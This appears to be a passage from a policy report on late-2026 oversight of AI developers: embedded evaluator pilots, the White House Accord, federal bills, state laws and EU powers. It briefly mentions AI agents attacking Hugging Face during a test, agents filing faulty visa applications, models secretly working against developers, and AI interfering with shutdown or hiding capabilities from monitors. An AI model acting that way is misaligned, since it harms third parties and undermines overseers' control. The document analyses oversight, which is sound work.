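| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, including during internal use | Six people for four months; OpenAI picks the staff they may interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and the monitors meant to catch it | Narrower than the assessment METR proposed in October |
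| Transluce | OpenAI's internal tests of whether its models behave as intended | Six weeks; OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published findings |

By December, METR had access at Anthropic close to an employee's, and OpenAI had agreed to a set of shorter and narrower pilots. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* both explain the conditions under which their staff will work, so readers can at least take that access into account when they judge the reports.

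Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. The rules for interviews are stricter. For example, if an engineer says that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can prove it another way, such as from the logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. This keeps unverified claims out of the published reports, but it also gives OpenAI some control over whether criticism from interviewees is published.

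Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to OpenAI employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, it has to bring in OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

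Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises OpenAI for its choice of assessors and for acting when nobody was forcing it to, but concludes that the pilots fall short of Altman's promise in September. That conclusion seems fair, because an employee studying a safety problem would not normally need permission to ask a colleague about it. Assessors are also most likely to hear about problems nobody thought to include in the assignment through conversations that don't need approval.

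Time and staff may limit the assessors as much as the rules do. The team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had a total of six days on site. Apollo's four months are a great improvement, but six people can't review everything that thousands of agents do. They will have to choose which claims to check and rely partly on OpenAI's monitors, which they are also supposed to assess.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published before Apollo's own pilot, warned that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions about development. METR can publish a warning about one of Anthropic's unreleased models, but Anthropic still decides whether its staff keep using it.

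## Audits, courts and legislatures as checks (September–December 2026)

The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI had no power to enforce their findings. The White House wanted developers to regulate themselves under a voluntary accord, with a presidential task force monitoring them. California, New York, Illinois and the EU had passed binding laws, but the federal proposals were still bills in December.

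### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The company signatories were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). The same day, Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for all AI.

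They promised four layers of control, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) summarises:

1. Internal controls monitor models during training and use for dangers such as hacking and biological threats, and keep them out of systems they aren't supposed to reach.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor also checks the controls.
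4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the team and the auditor and receives their reports.

The first layer applies during training, so the Accord covers models well before release, which is a real advantage over the August framework.

The Accord has no legal force. The signatories accepted only that it might make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law, and Trump called their promises "morally binding". A company could dismiss its auditor without breaking the law, but if it kept advertising the audit, regulators might pursue it for deceiving customers.

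The auditor checks only whether a company's controls operate properly, so it could truthfully report that a weak control had worked as designed. Crowell & Moring's summary mentions no duty to publish the audit or send it to the government.

The fourth layer depends on directors who can withstand pressure, and events at Nvidia in November give some reason to doubt that they can. Huang resigned as chief executive during a scandal over his relationship with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the board said on 17 November that it did not intend to bring him back, but reversed course within a week after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors. The dispute wasn't about model safety, but a board that gives way to the President over its chief executive might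 also give way over an audit.

The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which carries antitrust risk because they are competitors. Crowell & Moring notes that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits alleging that the companies coordinated to slow AI development. A voluntary accord cannot exempt such meetings from antitrust law, though Congress could.

On 3 December, administration officials and the companies set some deadlines, according to a White House statement reported by Reuters. By 31 December, each company was to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place. By 31 January 2027, the companies were to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance. An auditor could start work a month before the minimum standards existed, and the companies would write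 those standards themselves.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal AI policy. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael of the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, and the former AI adviser David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government, according to the Hindustan Times.

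The White House released few details, so most of what outsiders know about the Force's charter comes from press reports. The Force is to study risks to finance, energy, transport, agriculture, water and emergency services. It will also consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards. Its report must also cover civil liberties and the possible harm from too much regulation. The report is due to Trump and his chief of staff within 120 days, or by 1 February 2027 if the count began with the announcement.

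*Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) points out that the Force has no statutory authority. Clayton nevertheless spoke like a regulator on 17 October, saying, "The American people want to know the government is the cop on the beat" (MeriTalk, 2026). He cited Anthropic agents that had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. Officials told Anthropic to help those affected repair their systems. The Force could not itself punish Anthropic if it refused, but the Commerce Department had shown in June that other parts of the government could.

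Clayton may let the AI industry set up its own regulatory body for safety and security, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). He knows this model from his time as chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). American stockbrokers have an industry body that writes rules and disciplines members, but by law the SEC must approve most of its rules and can overturn its penalties. Without a similar law, nobody above an AI body would have the power to reject a weak rule.

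### An intelligence chief as overseer

Clayton can see the classified threshold for hacking ability and the intelligence behind it, which gives him some advantages as an overseer. When a cabinet secretary claims that Chinese spies might get a model, as Lutnick did in June, Clayton can find out whether any agency has evidence, whereas an ordinary regulator might have to take the claim on trust.

Clayton may also be fairly independent of the developers, although the intelligence agencies are their customers and want the newest models quickly. But he isn't independent of the government. The President can dismiss him at any time, and his report goes to the President's office. He also coordinates the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, so if anyone asked whether the NSA had misused its head start with covered models, he would be judging an agency whose work he oversees.

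The Force's other members add to the problem. Hegseth and Michael ran the Pentagon's campaign against Anthropic, and Sacks publicly defended the June shutdown. A company with a complaint about either episode would be taking it to people who ran or defended it.

Clayton could still oversee the companies strictly, especially if Congress required incident reports. Overseeing officials' own access is a separate job that needs somebody the President can't easily overrule. Congress has already given the intelligence agencies an inspector general who must report to its committees as well as to the director, and it could extend that officer's duties to cover unreleased AI models.

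### Bills in Congress

#### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July, with the Democrat Lori Trahan as co-author. Any company that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report when it released one, and tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Further duties depend on a company's size over the previous three years, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026):

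- A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending would also need a published safety framework and a yearly independent audit.
- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending would also have to let a licensed verification organisation assess its safety measures continuously.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is stricter about auditors than the Accord. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the result. It isn't clear whether joint sales, such as those of Anthropic and Accenture, would count as a financial interest. The bill also covers internal use. Large developers would normally send the Commerce Department a summary of its risks every three months, and the verification organisation would have to examine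 it too.

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk, present or impending, that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident would have to involve a weapon, crimes the model committed without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from control.

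A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could then go to the federal courts in Washington. Congress would receive every order.

If these rules had applied in June, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could have stayed offline longer. But Lutnick would have had to describe the danger in writing and state what Anthropic must do to end the order. Six days after his letter, four members of Congress were still asking him for that information.

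The bill would make this procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but an official could still cite another reason. Lutnick's letter was about the danger that foreign military intelligence would get the models, so a future Secretary might send the same letter under export law and avoid the new hearing.

One of two exemptions that benefit the government is in the definition of catastrophic risk, which excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government". A verification organisation would therefore have to consider whether criminals could use a model to attack a power grid, but not what might go wrong if the NSA lawfully used it to attack a foreign grid.

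The other exemption covers confidential releases. Giving GPT-5.6 to about 20 organisations would normally count as a release and require a public report. If the partners had agreed to keep the preview confidential for security reasons, OpenAI could have reported only to the Commerce Department until the wider launch. That is sensible for a two-week preview, but the bill sets no limit on how long a release may stay confidential, so the public might wait much longer for a report.

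#### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced a shorter bill on the same day, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would require large AI companies to be able to cut off users, stop a system from running and shut it down. The Homeland Security Secretary, acting through the cybersecurity agency CISA, could order a company to do these things after an incident, but would first have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

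An incident could involve a system interfering with a shutdown, hiding its capabilities from a monitor, or engaging in unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. It could also be a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend. The Secretary would have to find that an incident had already happened, so the power would not cover a dangerous model that hadn't yet caused one.

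The bill also excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI could argue that this covers its agents' attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a hacking test. Lieu presumably wanted to let companies provoke bad behaviour safely in a laboratory, but that reason no longer applies once a test reaches another company's computers.

The bill covers a company only if it sells access to a qualifying system and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A developer that kept its best system to itself and sold no other qualifying system would be exempt. So would anyone who runs a system or offers it to others only for personal, academic or non-commercial use, however capable the system is.

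A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order and 60 days to challenge it in the D.C. Circuit. A request for reconsideration would not suspend the order, and would count as refused if the Secretary didn't answer within five days. Congress would get a report on each order, but orders would have no expiry date.

#### The Remote Access Security Act

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. The bill is mainly about Chinese companies that rent restricted chips through cloud services, but it would let the Commerce Department control foreigners' use of American technology over a network. With that power, Lutnick would have had a much better legal basis for stopping foreign customers from talking to Fable 5, because he would not have needed to show that a conversation was an export.

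However, the bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act, which allows very little court review. The bill would make a letter like the one in June easier to defend, but it would not add a time limit or a hearing.

On 16 November, before Congress had acted on rented chips, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on Chinese developers' use of overseas data centres, according to Lau and colleagues. Lawmakers were also trying to use the annual defence bill to permanently ban China's remote access to the most advanced chips.

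#### Prospects for 2027

Congress had passed none of these bills by early December. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed Obernolte's bill as pending in committee in September. The bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by 18 November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

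Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. To override a Trump veto with every member voting, they would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Those votes look very hard to win for a bill creating a broad power over models. A duty to report incidents has a better chance, since Clayton has said he is considering one. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, also hopes for agreement on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

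Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. The original would stop states from setting their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk. Her new version would override only weaker state laws and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors.

Some Democrats want a special committee on AI, but several incoming committee leaders oppose giving up their authority over AI. The atomic energy committee shows that such a body can be valuable but may get too close to the industry.

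A more drastic bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public. It is the only one of these bills that would stop developers' own staff without first requiring an incident or an official finding about a particular model.

### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. They must also send the state's emergency office a summary of their assessments of internal risks, normally every three months, which the state keeps confidential. Obernolte's bill adopts the same three-month schedule and the exclusion of lawful federal activity found in California's definition of catastrophic risk.

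California's SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. Under the law, loss of control over a model is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack caused neither. The FRONTIER Act does not include that condition.

The California law also protects safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it doesn't list outside evaluators among the people they may tell. This gap matters more since the disputed dismissals at OpenAI.

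In autumn 2026 California added laws creating a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. This could help fill a gap in the Accord, which calls for an "independent" auditor but has no public test of who qualifies. A poor auditor is arguably worse than none, because customers may rely on its report.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, exempts accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research. Hardly any university can afford to train a frontier model, so the exemption adds little risk for now. It would be harder to justify if a university obtained a frontier model's weights from a company, because a thief could misuse weights stolen from the university as easily as weights stolen from the company.

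Illinois's SB 315 requires safety audits from 2028. Those audits may never happen, because Trahan's office lists SB 315 among the laws that the original FRONTIER Act was meant to displace. The federal bill would require its own yearly audits starting a year after enactment, so large developers might not go long without an audit even if the Illinois rule were displaced early.

None of the three state laws gives officials a general power to approve a model or choose its first users, though the state can seek penalties from developers who don't comply.

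### The EU's enforcement powers

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand a developer's documents. If those aren't enough, or if it suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then tell the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. A developer that refuses may be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

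These powers are stronger than anything in the American state laws, and a developer can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts. The main gap is that most of the rules apply only when a developer puts a model on the European market, so a company can avoid them by keeping the model in its American offices or giving it only to American partners. When the US government blocks European companies from using a new model, it also weakens the AI Office's claim to inspect that model.

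The Act's exclusion for military and national security systems limits the office further.

### The five questions applied to each measure

| Measure | Who decides? | By what published standard? | Who is exempt? | Who can review the decision? | When does it lapse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Each company | Its own; minimum standards due by 31 January 2027 | Companies that haven't signed | Its board committee and the auditor it hires | No set date |
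| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Commerce Secretary | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Lawful federal activity; developers below the computing threshold | A hearing officer, then federal courts in Washington | Orders after 45 or 90 days, unless renewed |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Homeland Security Secretary | A listed incident has happened | Personal, academic and non-commercial use; structured tests | The Secretary, then the D.C. Circuit | No set date |
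| Remote Access Security Act (bill) | Commerce Department | Risk to national security or foreign policy | US citizens and permanent residents | Courts, on narrow grounds | No set date |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | The developer, under threat of state penalties | The developer's published safety plan; audits in Illinois from 2028 | Smaller developers from many duties; university research in New York | Courts, if the state sues | No set date |
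| EU AI Act | European Commission | Duties in the Act, and "systemic risk" | Military and security systems; research before a model reaches the market | EU courts | No set date |

The FRONTIER Act is the only measure in the table that puts an end date on a restriction.

### What a lawful power to restrict would need

Few critics of the June letter want the government to have no power over a dangerous model. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress and Martijn Rasser, a vice president at the Special Competitive Studies Project, would both accept a temporary power. Rasser sets out a detailed plan in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). Amodei's essay of 12 September was mostly about evaluators and the pace of development, but his company has since drafted a bill that would limit when officials may block a model.

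The proposals broadly agree that officials should have to state a reason. Anthropic's draft uses almost the same thresholds as the FRONTIER Act, more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control.

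These figures leave the threshold inexact because they specify how bad the harm must be but not how likely. Commerce Secretaries might disagree about whether a 1 per cent chance of a billion-dollar attack meets the threshold.

Rasser wants a new agency, built on the Commerce Department's testing body CAISI, with leaders on fixed terms and several competing outside evaluators. Under his proposal, a restriction could continue only if an independent party had confirmed the danger and the agency had explained it in writing. In July he said CAISI had roughly 30 staff and had received about $30 million in total since 2024, and he cited estimates that it needed $84 million to $100 million a year. Without that money, the agency would probably have to rely on what a model's developer or a rival company said about the model.

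The agency would also have remedies short of a shutdown. For a narrow jailbreak it might order a patch and extra monitoring, and for a more serious one it might limit who could use the model. With these options, Fable 5 could have stayed available in June while Anthropic built the filter it added three weeks later.

Rasser's plan goes further than Conner's in requiring a 30-day review of every frontier model before release. He argues that companies can plan for a scheduled review but not for a letter that arrives on a Friday evening. That is true, but requiring reviews for every model would make an exceptional power routine, and the month's delay would be hardest on a small developer with one product.

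The main disagreement about court review is over who has to go to court. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington before it could stop a model, and no other agency could suspend one. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary act first and leaves the developer to ask for a hearing. Anthropic's version is closer to the test that the *Bernstein* judges applied to the encryption rules, a test that requires the censor to go to court. Anthropic's preference is unsurprising, since the company has just been through the alternative, in which the government acts first.

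Conner's Center for American Progress article would apply its safeguards "regardless of the authority used", and to open models as well as closed ones. This is Conner's most useful addition, because an official could not avoid the safeguards by calling a safety order an export control. The article also adds a possible congressional override, which would be the hardest part to create. Since 1983 the Supreme Court has not allowed Congress to cancel an official's decision by a simple vote, so Congress would have to pass a law, which the President could veto.

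These proposals cover restrictions in much more detail than exemptions. Neither the text of the AI Kill Switch Act nor the summary of the FRONTIER Act contains criteria for who may keep using a model while an order is in force. Both give the right of appeal to the developer, so a customer such as Legion, or a bank that officials left off a list of trusted partners, would get no new way to object. An official could follow the FRONTIER Act's procedure exactly and still choose in private which users to exempt.

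### Speed and secrecy

One objection to these checks is that a dangerous model can cause harm before a hearing takes place. Someone with a working jailbreak can attack a hospital the same afternoon, and once a thief has copied the weights, no order can recover them.

Rasser answers that an emergency review checks one claim and doesn't have to re-examine the whole model. His agency would already have test results from before the release. It would have 72 hours to decide whether a reported jailbreak worked and could then impose a temporary order, with a full written decision within 30 days. Seventy-two hours may still be too long during an attack, though the developer can usually block the attacker's account at once.

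Courts can also act quickly. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, if necessary without hearing the other side. In an emergency, the Attorney General may approve surveillance for spying inside the United States and then has seven days to apply to a special court. Congress could use the same arrangement for AI models, letting officials act at once but making the order lapse if they didn't go to a judge within a week. Under that rule, Lutnick could still have acted on the Friday evening, but he would have had to go to a judge by the following Friday to keep the order against Anthropic in force.

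Without such a deadline, review after the event can come too late to matter. Anthropic waited 17 days for a temporary injunction in its case against the Pentagon, and the June controls ended before any court ruled on them.

The other objection is that hearings and written findings reveal secrets. If a public order had described how to get around Fable's safeguards while Anthropic was still repairing them, it would have helped attackers. An auditor who visits several laboratories learns information that competitors and foreign spies would pay for.

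Officials can deal with much of this by separating the reasons from the method. Rasser wants public findings alongside classified assessments. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could black out parts of a published report for security reasons, but would have to explain the omission and give the Commerce Department the full version. The developer could also make auditors read sensitive files on its premises and forbid them to take copies. Judges can handle classified evidence too, as the surveillance court does in private, although that court usually hears only the government's side.
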